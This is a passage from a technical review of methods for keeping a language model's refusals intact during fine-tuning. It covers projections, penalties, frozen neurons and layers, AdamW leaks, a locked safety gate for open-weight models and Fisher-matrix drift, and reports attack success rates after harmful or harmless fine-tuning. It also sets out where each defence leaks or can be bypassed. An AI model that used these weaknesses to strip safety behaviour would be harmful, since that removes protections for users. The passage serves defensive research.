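Projecting out a feature during training can go badly wrong if the feature should stay active. In the toy network, projecting out f sets it to 0 during training, leaving y = u·h. The gradients of w2 and v are then zero, so training raises the output through u and w1, which end near 1.63 and 1.84. With the projection switched off, f returns at 2 × 1.84 = 3.7, well above its original value of 2. The output is then 6.7, the sum of the 3 that training built on the parallel path and the 3.7 from the feature. The toy exaggerates the problem because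 f is half of the output's input, whereas Nadaf's projection removed less than 0.1% of the dimensions. The mismatch is still real, because the model learns the new task without the feature and then runs with it.

Later layers can also recompute the feature from the information that remains. A projection at layer 18 does not stop layers 19 to 23 from writing along the same direction, and nothing removes the feature if it is written after layer 30.

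### Penalising movement

A feature penalty leaves the forward and backward passes alone and changes the loss. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used one to protect their 20 chosen latents. They ran a frozen copy of the original model on the same training text and compared each latent's activity z_k with its original value z_k⁰:

L_total = L_task + λ L_block

L_block = average over tokens of [ Σ_{k∈K⁺} max(0, z_k − z_k⁰)² + Σ_{k∈K⁻} max(0, z_k⁰ − z_k)² ]

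K⁺ contains the latents that rose during misaligned fine-tuning, and K⁻ contains those that fell. The penalty is one-sided, so it doesn't apply when a latent in K⁺ falls. Keeping a feature exactly where it was would require penalising movement in both directions.

The penalty has an advantage over freezing one layer or filtering one matrix because it responds to changes in the feature's activity regardless of which weight caused them. If an update to any earlier layer changes that activity, the loss rises, and every trainable weight below the feature receives a gradient that opposes the change.

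But the opposition starts only after the feature has moved. Adding λ(f − 2)² to the toy network's loss has no effect at all on the first step, because the slope of the penalty is zero at f = 2. The feature jumps to 2.52, just as it does with no block. Nor does the penalty guarantee a full return. If v and u cannot change, then y = f, and the lowest total loss lies where

(f − 3) + 2λ(f − 2) = 0, so f = 2 + 1/(1 + 2λ)

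The leftover movement is 0.33 for λ = 1 and 0.05 for λ = 10. It shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero.

When v and u can change, the task and the penalty no longer conflict. Setting v = 1.4 and u = 0.2 while f stays at 2 makes both terms zero. This holds for any λ, so even a very strong penalty doesn't prevent compensation.

The choice of text also matters. Ustaomeroglu and Qu calculated the penalty only on the tokens of the training answers, not the prompts. That is reasonable for a persona that shows up in the model's own writing, but it would be a poor way to protect a "harmful request" feature while training on cooking questions. The feature is almost inactive on such text both before and after fine-tuning, so the penalty could stay near zero even if the feature largely stopped responding to harmful requests. This kind of block needs some examples that activate the protected feature.

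### When protection is exact

The four things one might want to preserve (a weight, the feature's activity, its effect and the behaviour) call for progressively wider freezing. In the toy network, training ends as follows:

| Frozen weights | Activity f | Effect v·f | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| w2 | 2.4 | 2.88 | 3 |
| w1, w2 | 2 | 2.8 | 3 |
| w1, w2, v | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| w1, w2, v, u | 2 | 2 | 2 |

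The feature can be written as a function f(x; θ_up), where θ_up includes every parameter on any path from the input x to the feature. If fine-tuning changes none of these parameters, it doesn't change the feature's value on any input. In a transformer, θ_up includes the token embeddings, all the attention and MLP modules below the feature, their normalisation parameters and any adapters attached to them. If fine-tuning can still update any of these parameters, the feature will stay exactly the same only by chance.

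The output needs a second condition. If R stands for the layers that turn the feature and everything else into an answer, then

y(x) = R(f(x; θ_up), other activations; θ_down)

For y to stay the same on old inputs whatever the new training does, θ_down must also stay fixed, and the other activations must not change. Freezing the weights that read the feature is not enough. In the third row of the table, v is frozen, but u rises to 1 and supplies the missing output by itself.

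In a transformer, training can also change a protected feature's effect through normalisation. Most models divide the residual stream vector by its length before each module reads it. Suppose the vector has a component of 3 along the feature's direction d and 4 in other directions, so its length is 5. After normalisation, the feature's component is 0.6. If training raises the other part to 7.2, the length becomes 7.8 and the feature's normalised component falls to 0.38. The feature's activity is still 3 and the weights that read it are the same, but its effect is smaller.

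Together, the two conditions rule out any change to the old computation. A model that meets both can learn something new only in a separate readout, and the old readout must run alone when the old behaviour is needed.

Mallya and Lazebnik (2017) built image classifiers that work this way in *PackNet*. They took VGG-16, a network trained to label ImageNet photographs, and set the smallest 50% or 75% of the weights in each layer to zero. They then retrained the remaining weights to recover most of the lost accuracy, and froze them. The zeroed positions could then hold weights for a new task, such as identifying bird species. The new task had its own output layer and could also use the frozen weights. Mallya and Lazebnik repeated the process for each further task.

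A stored mask records which weights belong to which task. To run the original task, the network sets all later weights to zero and computes exactly what it did before those weights were trained. Mallya and Lazebnik also froze the biases and, in networks with batch normalisation, the running averages, which change during training without any gradient. With 75% of the weights removed, the ImageNet error rose from 28.4% to 30.9% and stayed there after the network learned three more tasks. The error was 39.2% with *Learning without Forgetting*, which adds a loss term to preserve the old outputs.

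Freezing alone did not achieve this. The new weights feed into the same units as the old ones, so when all of them are switched on, a unit responds differently to an old photograph even though its old weights haven't changed. PackNet therefore cannot perform all its tasks at once, and someone has to specify which task a photograph belongs to.

A detachable LoRA adapter gives a chat model the same guarantee, since removing it restores the original model exactly. But requests to a chat model carry no task label. A harmful request can arrive in the middle of the new task, and if the adapter is attached then, it runs alongside the old readout. Detaching the adapter at the right time would require another component, which could make mistakes.

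### Faults in the optimiser

All the rules so far assume that the weights move exactly opposite to the gradient. Most language-model training uses AdamW, an optimiser that transforms the gradient first. With ρ for the strength of weight decay, its update is

θ ← θ − η m/(√s + ε) − ηρθ

Here m is a running average of past gradients, s is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Both averages include a correction for the first few steps. The last term is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, separated it from the loss gradient because Adam's scaling would otherwise distort it.

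As a result, setting a weight's gradient to zero does not freeze it. The decay term remains, and in the widely used PyTorch software it multiplies the weight by 1 − ηρ at each step, as *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) sets out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical decay for language models. At a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁴, a supposedly frozen weight is then left after 10,000 steps with

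(1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.905

of its original value, a loss of about 9.5%. If both w1 and w2 in the toy network shrank like this, f would fall from 2 to 1.64.

Weight decay barely shrinks the weights in a short run. Grant and colleagues used a decay of 0.01 and a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for 147 steps, which would shrink a weight by less than 0.002%.

If a block starts partway through training, weights can also keep moving after their gradients become zero. With the usual setting, m retains 90% of its value at each step, so a weight that had been moving steadily moves further by the equivalent of about nine steps.

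Leaving a whole matrix out of the optimiser avoids both faults. PyTorch skips a parameter that has no gradient but still updates one whose gradient is zero. For single weights within a matrix, the reliable method is to copy the original values back after every step.

Gradient projection fails in a less obvious way. Averaging past gradients is harmless if the protected direction d is fixed and the projection is active from the start, because an average of vectors orthogonal to d is also orthogonal to d. Dividing by √s breaks this orthogonality. On the first step, m equals the gradient and √s equals its absolute value, so each weight moves by almost exactly the learning rate, and only the sign of its gradient matters.

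Suppose d points along (1, 1, 1) and the projected gradient is (2, −1, −1). The gradient is orthogonal to d because its entries sum to zero. Its signs are (1, −1, −1), which sum to −1, so a step along the signs has a component along d equal to a third of the step's length, even though the projection removed that component from the gradient.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *UP-MOPD*, with two tasks whose gradients are (2, −1) and (0, 3). A step along −(1, 1) lowers both losses. Adam might scale the step's two coordinates by 0.1 and 1, and the scaled step would raise the first task's loss. They prove that projecting the gradient gives the same result as projecting the final step under plain gradient descent. The results differ under AdamW, and they recommend projecting the optimiser's full step, including weight decay.

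The size of the leak depends on how unevenly Adam scales the coordinates, as *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) shows, and perfectly even scaling would cause none. In a matrix with thousands of rows, the leftover should usually be a much smaller share of the step than in the three-number example, but small leaks that point the same way add up. It is also simple to measure. If P projects onto the protected directions and D is Adam's scaling, *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses the ratio

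‖P D u‖ / ‖D u‖

for a projected gradient u, and compares it with the same ratio for the unprojected gradient. Nadaf recorded how much of the actual weight update lay in the protected subspace, which would reveal a leak from any cause.

Projecting the final step gives the geometric guarantee but does not necessarily preserve more behaviour. In *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested projection before and after Adam on Mistral-7B, using the gradient of the loss on old examples as the protected direction. Projecting before Adam preserved 54.6% of the old answers on two separate test sets, compared with 3.7% for projecting after it.

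Some blocks fail because they never run. Activation projections usually rely on hooks, small functions that the software calls whenever a layer produces its output. A hook attached to the wrong place raises no error, and the finished model looks like one from an ordinary fine-tuning run. Nadaf counted the hook calls after the first training step and rejected any run that had none.

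## Freezing weights: results on safety behaviour

Freezing weights is the simplest block to apply. In 2024, Wei and colleagues tried it on Llama-2-7B-chat, using the safety scores they had already calculated for its weights. The results were discouraging, but several later studies that froze larger units of the model have reported better ones.

### Freezing single weights

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 10, 50 or 100 Alpaca examples while freezing a growing share of the weights with the highest safety scores. They then gave it 100 harmful requests along with its usual system prompt. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase from a list.

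| Weights frozen | Attack success, 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

With 50 or 100 fine-tuning examples, freezing almost half the model's weights did not change attack success, and freezing two-thirds lowered it by five or six percentage points, which could be chance. The only clear benefit came with ten examples, and even then the model answered 23% of harmful requests. Some of that benefit may be unrelated to safety weights, since freezing a random two-thirds of the model would also limit how much ten examples can change it.

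The specialised set of weights whose deletion had destroyed the model's refusals came from roughly the top 5% by safety score. Freezing the top 10% should therefore have covered the whole set, but it did not keep the model refusing. Attack success with ten examples was 52%, compared with 53% without freezing.

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways around the original safety mechanism, an idea they credit to Lee and colleagues. Wei's group measured refusals but did not look for these pathways, so this is only one possible explanation.

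Leakage is another, because a frozen weight can receive different inputs once the layers before it have changed. The ranking method also left a gap. The percentages in the table match freezing the top 10, 20, 30, 50 and 70% of the attention and MLP weights, which make up about 96% of the model. If the ranking was again within each matrix row, even the strictest setting left about 30% of every row trainable. In a row of 4,096 weights, that would have been about 1,200, enough to change what the neuron responds to. Across the whole model, more than 2 billion weights could still change.

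### Freezing whole neurons and layers

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, reported the opposite result. They found that freezing 7.5% of a model's components preserved its safety while it learned new tasks. These components were whole neurons and input channels, and they concluded that safety resides at this level and not in single weights.

To find the units, Li and Kim deleted groups of them and sorted the groups by which abilities the model lost. In Llama-2-7B-chat, deleting the 1.3% of units that served only safety raised the average attack success rate from 10% to 66%, while accuracy on general tests fell from 58.3% to 56.9%. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the safety-only units made up 1.4%. The 7.5% that Li and Kim froze must therefore include units that also support other abilities, which may be why freezing them worked better than freezing specialised components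 alone.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, identified a short run of adjacent layers in the middle of the model that are crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. They froze these layers and trained the rest. According to seminar slides on the paper from Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, they tested this with ordinary data, openly harmful data, and data meant to weaken safety implicitly or through a backdoor. Models with these layers frozen gave far fewer harmful answers than fully fine-tuned ones and did about as well on the task. The study covered few models, relied on a small proprietary dataset of 721 items and did not test strong, varied jailbreaks, according to the same slides.

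Freezing the middle layers leaves the earlier and later layers trainable, so both leakage and compensation remain possible. The frozen layers may still include those where most of the damage happens, since the divergence that Cao and colleagues saw also began around the middle layers.

*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that the middle layers have the most influence on refusals. The researchers scaled the weights of one layer at a time up or down by 10% or 20%, then counted how many harmless requests the model refused. In Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, layer 13 of 32 had the largest effect. However, they searched only from layer 11 onwards, arguing that earlier layers lack safety awareness.

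Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, found the crucial parts much earlier. They define a neuron as one row or column of a weight matrix. They switched neurons off and kept those whose absence changed a layer's output by more than a threshold on every harmful request in a set:

‖h(x) without the neuron − h(x)‖ ≥ ε, for every harmful request x

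The selected neurons held less than 1% of the parameters. In Llama-2-7B-chat, 77% of them were in attention modules, and switching off those in the first ten layers was enough to break refusals almost completely. Disabling about 0.5% of the model's neurons raised the average attack success rate from 4.2% to 87.2%, compared with 6.0% when the same number of random neurons were disabled.

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2025) also searched for safety neurons and put about 5% of neurons in that group. The sets found in these studies differ in size and location, but each study showed that its own set mattered. The findings are compatible if a refusal requires many steps, because breaking any one of them would prevent it. In that case, freezing one step would offer little assurance about the others.

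The prompts used to find safety neurons also limit which ones are protected. Zhao and colleagues repeated their search in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese, and the safety neurons for two languages typically overlapped by less than 30%. Freezing only the neurons found with English requests might leave most of the safety neurons for Thai unprotected.

### Whether the results conflict

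The layer-aware filtering paper classes safety layers, the work of Zhao and colleagues, *Towards Secure Tuning* and *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* as parameter freezing. But Zhao and colleagues protected refusals before the user's fine-tuning, rather than by freezing safety neurons during it. They trained the model to refuse using only the safety neurons that its general abilities did not rely on. They reasoned that the user's fine-tuning would mostly change the neurons behind general abilities and leave those safety neurons alone.

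Freezing weights gave partial protection. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, Llama-2-7B-chat had a harmful score of 26 with freezing and 41 without it, while Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 41 with freezing and 79 without it. The score is an average attack success rate, so both models still produced many harmful answers.

| Study | What stays fixed during the new task | Fine-tuning data | Result |
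|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Up to 67% of weights, chosen singly | 10 to 100 Alpaca examples | 85–94% attack success after 50 or more examples |
| Li and Kim | 7.5% of components, as whole units | New tasks | Model kept its safety |
| *Safety Layers* | Adjacent middle layers | Ordinary, harmful, implicit and backdoor data | Far fewer harmful answers than full fine-tuning |
| Zhao and colleagues | Nothing; they strengthened safety neurons beforehand | Maths word problems | Harmful score of 26 instead of 41, and 41 instead of 79 |

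The studies in the table differ too much to contradict each other directly. Wei and colleagues probably never froze a complete neuron, whereas the two freezing methods reported to work froze whole neurons or layers. Freezing a neuron's complete row of weights at least ensures that it responds to the same inputs in the same way.

The tests also differ in difficulty. After Li and Kim removed the safety-only units from Llama-2, attacks succeeded 19% of the time with a system prompt and 84% of the time without one. Wei and colleagues included the system prompt and used requests with no jailbreak, which is an easy test for a chat model. Failing an easy test is strong evidence that a block doesn't work, but passing one is much weaker evidence that it does.

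Two studies can fine-tune on different samples of the same dataset and affect refusals very differently, so a block that seems to work on one sample of Alpaca might fail on another. In the layer-aware filtering experiments, Llama-3.1-8B began with an attack success rate of 3.5% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Training on 1,000 random Alpaca examples raised it to 18.5%. Training on the 1,000 examples that the method rated most dangerous raised it to 39%, although all of them looked harmless, and training on the 1,000 it rated safest lowered it to 0%.

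Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, measured how much such choices matter. They fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets with several LoRA settings, and tested every version on 1,840 harmful requests. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first one or two passes over the data, then less common. Researchers who stop training after one pass could therefore reach a different conclusion from those who train for five.

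The choice of benchmark could also reverse the result. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful answers than before on one benchmark and more on another. The automated judge also made mistakes. Models trained on multiple-choice questions often answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Checking answers against a list of refusal phrases, as Wei and colleagues did, has the same weakness, because gibberish that contains none of the phrases counts as a successful attack.

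The results suggest that freezing scattered weights does very little, but freezing whole neurons or layers can slow the loss of refusals. How long that protection lasts is less certain, because these methods all leave most of the model, or at least the layers on either side of the frozen ones, free to change.

### A locked component in an open-weight model

In the work described so far, the person fine-tuning the model wants to keep its refusals. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train them, and some people may want to remove the refusals. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes releasing a model in which most weights remain trainable but one small safety component, called a Unidirectional Safety Gate, stays locked.

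The gate sits after the last transformer layer and blocks examples, not parameters. The developer first runs a set of harmful questions and answers through the model and records the activations h. These vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A fixed matrix W picks out the directions in which the harmful activations are close to zero, and the gate calculates

r(h) = ‖hW‖ / ‖h‖

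A small ratio means an example resembles the harmful set. If r(h) is at or below a threshold τ, the gate sets the gradient to zero, so the layers before the gate learn nothing from that example. Other examples train the model normally.

The original design is meant to block the gradient without an explicit rule. A "cubic layer" multiplies h by the number s = hWhᵀ, and every term of its gradient contains hW, which is close to zero for harmful examples. To keep the model's outputs the same, an "inverse adapter" then divides by s, which it can recover from the scaled vector y = sh because yWyᵀ = s³. But these two operations cancel exactly in the forward pass, so they also cancel in the backward pass under the ordinary chain rule. In the experiments, the threshold rule blocks the gradient.

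Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of harmful examples. Without protection, Llama's attack success rate rose from 1% to 74% on the first set, from 4% to 37% on the second and from 3.5% to 78% on the third. With the gate, the rate did not change for either model on any of the three sets.

That perfect score shows only that the gate works on examples the developer already has. On two of the sets, Huang and colleagues built the gate from the same 100 examples that the attacker trained on. On the third, they used some harmful examples to build the gate and others to set its threshold. They chose a threshold that blocked every reference example, and the attack trained only the last five transformer layers, all of which lie before the gate. With every gradient blocked, those layers could not learn, so attack success was almost certain to stay the same.

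Harmful examples from the same source that were not used to build W also tended to have lower ratios than safe ones. This separation survived mild further training on unfamiliar data, but larger updates could erase it. The defence also assumes that nobody removes, bypasses or replaces the gate. Huang and colleagues exclude such attacks as too expensive for the low-budget attacker they consider, and offer only a preliminary method for making removal harder.

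The gate also does not address the loss of refusals caused by training on harmless data, since it is designed to let harmless examples through. Huang and colleagues trained gated models on Alpaca for four passes and tracked whether the gate still separated harmful from safe examples, but they did not track whether the models still refused.

Blocking harmful examples can also stop the model from learning from safe ones. On the two easier datasets, the gate let through the gradients of every safe example. On the third, BeaverTails, it let through 79% for Qwen and 69% for Llama, so the models learned nothing from up to 31% of the safe examples. The gate blocks more safe examples as the developer tries to cover more kinds of harm. With Qwen and a threshold that blocked 95% of harmful examples, all the safe examples passed when the developer built the gate from about 200 harmful examples, but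 just over 60% passed when the developer used 500.

### Training only the least important weights

Another approach is to train a small, chosen part of the model and freeze the rest. *LoKI* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2026) does this with the last weight matrix of each MLP module, which writes the module's output to the residual stream. Each row of the matrix produces one number in that output.

To score a row, they scale its output z from zero up to its actual value and average the gradient of the correct answer's logit along the way:

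importance = ∫₀¹ ∂L(αz)/∂z dα

Here L is the logit, not the training loss. They calculate this on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and select the rows that most often rank lowest within their layer. Every layer gets the same number of trainable rows.

This balance between layers mattered more than the rows' scores. When Wang and colleagues trained 10% of the rows in a small Qwen model with the layers balanced, its general test scores fell by an average of 8.9%. Training the lowest-scoring 10% across the whole model, without balancing the layers, lowered them by 30.5%, which is not much better than the 39.0% drop from training the highest-scoring rows. Low-scoring rows also contribute to performance, since setting the lowest-scoring 1% to zero in Llama-3.1-8B reduced its test scores by 11.4%, compared with 36.7% for the highest-scoring 1%.

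LoKI preserves general ability, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether it preserves refusals. It could even weaken them. LoKI chooses which rows to train by scoring them on MMLU, which contains exam questions, so a row that matters only when the model declines a harmful request would probably get a low score and be chosen for training. Scoring the rows on refusals as well should reduce this risk.

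### What freezing costs the new task

The LoKI experiments show how task learning changes with the share of frozen weights. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to call software tools and Qwen2.5-0.5B to rank search results. The table gives accuracy for tool calling and, for ranking, the difference from full fine-tuning on a measure of how often the top result is relevant. The last column gives the average fall in performance across six general tests.

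| Model | Weights frozen | Task result | General ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.7% | 56.8% | 0.3% |
| | 95.3% | 58.2% | 0.9% |
| | 93.0% | 58.9% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 99.0% | −3.1% | 6.1% |
| | 97.9% | −2.3% | 8.9% |
| | 95.8% | +0.2% | 1.7% |
| | 93.7% | +1.0% | 0.5% |

Freezing more weights reduced task performance only slightly. The untrained Qwen model scored 78.1% below the fully fine-tuned one, so training only 1% of the weights achieved about 96% of the gain from full fine-tuning. On the tool-calling task, a standard LoRA model scored 58.3% but lost 16.1% of its general ability. These effects are milder than the layer-aware filtering paper suggests when it warns that freezing methods "inherently limit model adaptability".

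Wang and colleagues used lower learning rates when they trained more of Qwen's weights, so the Qwen results do not isolate the effect of freezing. The rate with 30% of the rows trainable was 0.4 times the rate with 10%. The lower rate may explain why the model forgot less when more of its weights could change.

It is harder to measure how much a block that preserves refusals reduces performance on the fine-tuning task, because many safety studies fine-tune on Alpaca, which has no standard measure of success. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore used tasks with answers they could check. They tested SafeLoRA, which projects some LoRA updates onto the difference between a base model and its chat version instead of freezing weights.

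The loss in accuracy from SafeLoRA depended heavily on its settings. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on GSM8K, ordinary LoRA reached 68.5% accuracy and gave harmful answers to 6.9% of the test requests. The safest SafeLoRA version lowered the harmful rate to 2.5%, but its accuracy was only 49.7%. Another SafeLoRA version, trained with different settings, reached 67.8% accuracy with a harmful rate of 3.2%.

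## Why an update that avoids protected directions can still do damage

Gradient projection lets every weight change, provided that the update avoids certain directions. Refusals that depend on those directions should therefore survive. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) call this reassurance "illusory" in an abstract listed under the unrelated title *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*. They argue that training can curve into the sensitive directions even when its first step avoids them. However, their argument is about ordinary gradient descent, and projecting every step changes the result.

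### Measuring which directions are sensitive

The argument needs a measure of how much a small change to the weights θ alters the model's safe answers. The usual choice is the *Fisher matrix*

F = average of (∇ log p)(∇ log p)ᵀ

where p is the probability that the model gives to a safe answer, and the average runs over many prompts and answers. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a small amount Δθ, then

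damage ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

Damage here means the drop in the average log-probability of the ideal safe answers. Turbal and colleagues assume that the aligned model already answers ideally, so no small change can improve it, and the formula therefore has no first-order term.

Each eigenvector of F is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue λ gives the sensitivity along that direction. Moving a distance s along it causes damage of ½λs². A move of 0.1 causes damage of 0.5 when λ = 100 and 0.00005 when λ = 0.01. The *sensitive subspace* is spanned by the few eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

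Fine-tuning updates can reach such a subspace because they follow the structure of the task, and the gradient changes direction as the weights move. A random update would almost entirely miss it. In a model with 8 billion weights, a ten-dimensional subspace would receive, on average, one part in 800 million of a random update's squared length, which is why many people expected fine-tuning on harmless data to be safe.

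### How the drift builds up

Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss at the start, and H the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. For very small steps, let t be the learning rate times the number of steps. The weights then move by

θ(t) − θ(0) = −t g + ½t² Hg + smaller terms

The first term is the initial direction of travel. The second is an acceleration, which arises because the gradient changes as the parameters move. Even if g has no component in the sensitive subspace, Hg may have one.

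The *Alignment Instability Condition* describes when this happens. It requires that a few directions carry almost all the sensitivity, that the first gradient almost entirely avoids them, and that the acceleration does not. If P projects onto the sensitive subspace, the last requirement is

‖F^½ P Hg‖ ≥ γ

for some positive number γ, called the curvature coupling. The factor F^½ weights each direction by its sensitivity. The drift into the subspace, weighted in the same way, is then at least about ½γt². Damage is half the square of the drift, which gives about ⅛γ²t⁴.

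Turbal and colleagues call this a quartic onset. It would make a collapse look sudden even though the underlying curve is smooth, because safety barely changes at first and then deteriorates quickly. If the first gradient overlaps with the sensitive subspace, the drift grows as t and the damage as t², so safety starts to deteriorate earlier.

An example with two weights, a and b, shows the mechanism. Training starts at a = b = 0, and the task loss is

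L = −a − 0.5ab

Suppose safety depends only on b, with damage 50b². The gradient of L is (−1 − 0.5b, −0.5a). At the start it equals (−1, 0), so the first step doesn't change b. With a learning rate of 0.1, that step moves a to 0.1. The gradient is now (−1, −0.05), so the second step moves b to 0.005.

For very small steps, b is about t²/4. As t doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.4, b rises from about 0.0025 to 0.01 to 0.04, and the damage rises from about 0.0003 to 0.005 to 0.08. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies b by four and the damage by sixteen. The formula gives the same damage, ⅛ × 25 × t⁴ = 3.125t⁴, since γ is 5 here.

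Guo and colleagues fine-tuned models on subsets of harmless data chosen for high or low gradient conflict with safety, and on random subsets. All of the subsets weakened refusals to a similar degree. A developer who checks the first gradient and then trains without restriction would therefore have little protection.

### Projecting every update

The theorem describes a run that starts orthogonal to the sensitive subspace and then follows the full gradient. A projection defence instead removes the sensitive component from every update. In the example, b then stays at exactly 0 and a continues to grow. The damage is zero at t = 0.4 and at any later time.

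The same holds with billions of weights. If PΔθ = 0 at every step, the sum of the steps also has no component in the subspace. The acceleration affects the weights only through later gradients, and the projection removes the component in the subspace from those too. This is exact under plain gradient descent, but Adam can reintroduce some of that component if the projection is applied before Adam computes its update.

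The theorem better fits the narrower claim in Turbal and colleagues' abstract, that their conditions show when "static first-order protection can fail". A fixed projection can fail, but for reasons other than the drift in the example.

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a fixed projection that, like Adam-NSCL's, works on the input side of each matrix. Before fine-tuning, the method records the inputs X that harmful prompts produce at each protected weight matrix and calculates a projection Π such that ΠX = 0. It replaces every weight update ΔW with ΔWΠ, so the matrix's outputs on those inputs stay the same however many updates accumulate. The method also constrains activations separately.

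The unprojected drift in the theorem therefore cannot occur along the directions that Π removes. But as with Adam-NSCL, the guarantee covers only the recorded inputs, and a new harmful prompt may produce different inputs.

There is also some direct evidence that blocking a direction helps. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) is based on the idea that fine-tuning pulls a model back towards its state in an earlier, larger phase of training. The researchers used the model's training history to define a "reversion direction". The cosine between this direction and the change in the model's activations was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by step 20. Blocking motion along the direction cut the share of harmful responses from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little reduction in task performance.

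Some harmfulness remained, so one direction did not account for all of it. The cosine was already 0.43 after a single update, so the drift started at once, unlike in the two-weight example. These measurements are of activations, so they do not directly show how the weights overlapped with a Fisher subspace. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues tracked weights and also found that drift was fastest at the beginning. Both results look more like immediate overlap than a slow curve into a direction that training initially avoided.

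### When the sensitive directions turn

A fixed projection protects the directions that were sensitive at the start. As the weights change, the Fisher matrix changes too, and other directions may become sensitive. A small change to the example shows how much this can matter. Replace the damage 50b² with

damage = 50(b − a²/4)²

At the starting point, the two formulas have the same Fisher matrix, and b is the only sensitive direction. But in the new formula, damage is zero along a curve, b = a²/4. The table gives the damage at t = 0.4, assuming very small steps.

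| Training rule | Damage 50b² | Damage 50(b − a²/4)² |
|---|---|---|
| No projection | 0.08 | 0.00001 |
| Remove b from every update | 0 | 0.08 |
| Remove the currently sensitive direction | 0 | 0 |

In the curved valley, the fixed projection causes the damage because it holds b at 0, while safety requires b to rise with a. Unprojected training happens to follow the valley almost perfectly. A projection that recalculates the sensitive direction at every step also stays in the valley, because it lets b change with a.

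The unprojected run also shows that the three conditions alone do not guarantee t⁴ damage. They hold at the starting point of the curved valley, as they do in the original example, but the damage there grows only as t⁸. The main proof does not account for this because it drops an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t.

An appendix to the theory limits how far the sensitive subspace can turn, assuming that the Fisher matrix changes at most in proportion to the distance the weights have moved. The limit comes from the Davis–Kahan theorem and is tighter when the gap between the eigenvalues inside the subspace and those outside it is large. Turning subtracts a term ρt² from the lower bound on the drift, so the bound still implies t⁴ growth only if the coupling γ is strong enough. The appendix gives the requirement as γ > ρ, but the bound is ½γt² − ρt², which is positive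 only if γ > 2ρ. In the curved valley ρ is at least as large as γ, so the appendix's result does not apply.

All of this concerns training without projection. The appendix gives an upper bound on how fast the subspace can turn, but it does not prove that a fixed projection fails. The curved valley shows that a fixed projection can fail, but how often this happens in language models is an empirical question.

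Guo and colleagues' measurements suggest that the geometry can change quickly. They estimated the safety Fisher matrix from 100 safety prompts paired with refusals and used its largest eigenvalue to measure sharpness. Safety training had lowered sharpness about 100-fold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, sharpness fell further in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's MLP output matrix. For a model trained on science questions, the corresponding sharpness of its science Fisher matrix rose only 1.2-fold.

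These figures track the size of the largest eigenvalue, which can change while the direction of its eigenvector stays the same. The rise may also be partly due to the lost refusals. When a model assigns refusals a low probability, the gradient of their log-probability tends to be larger, which makes a Fisher matrix built from those gradients larger too. Even so, a projection calculated before training would use sensitivities that were out of date after fine-tuning on only 100 examples.

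Guo and colleagues also tested ASAM, an optimisation method that steers training towards flatter regions of the loss. It reduced the early drop in refusals, but its protection weakened with more fine-tuning data, as LoRA's did.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* instead repairs the model after fine-tuning. It uses second-order information to raise the loss on harmful answers while preserving performance on the task. The method relies on the finding that fine-tuned models keep the geometric structure of their loss on harmful content. This is hard to reconcile with an 11-fold rise in sharpness, unless the overall shape survives while particular layers change.

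Recalculating the projection during training would handle gradual turning, but it would require repeated passes over safety data. It would still be approximate because real steps have a finite length, so a step along the valley's current direction lands slightly outside the valley. In the curved example, a first step of 0.1 causes damage of about 0.0003 even though it is orthogonal to the sensitive direction.

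### Directions left outside the projection

A projection also protects only a limited number of directions. In the model that Guo and colleagues started from, before its extra safety training, the largest eigenvalue in each weight matrix made up 49% of the sum of the top 64, and the top five made up 66%, on average across the network. Protecting five directions per matrix would therefore leave out about a third of the sensitivity measured by those 64 eigenvalues.

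Directions with small eigenvalues can still matter because training can move the weights a long way along them. Moving the weights along a direction with 1% of the top sensitivity does as much damage as moving them a tenth as far along the most sensitive direction.

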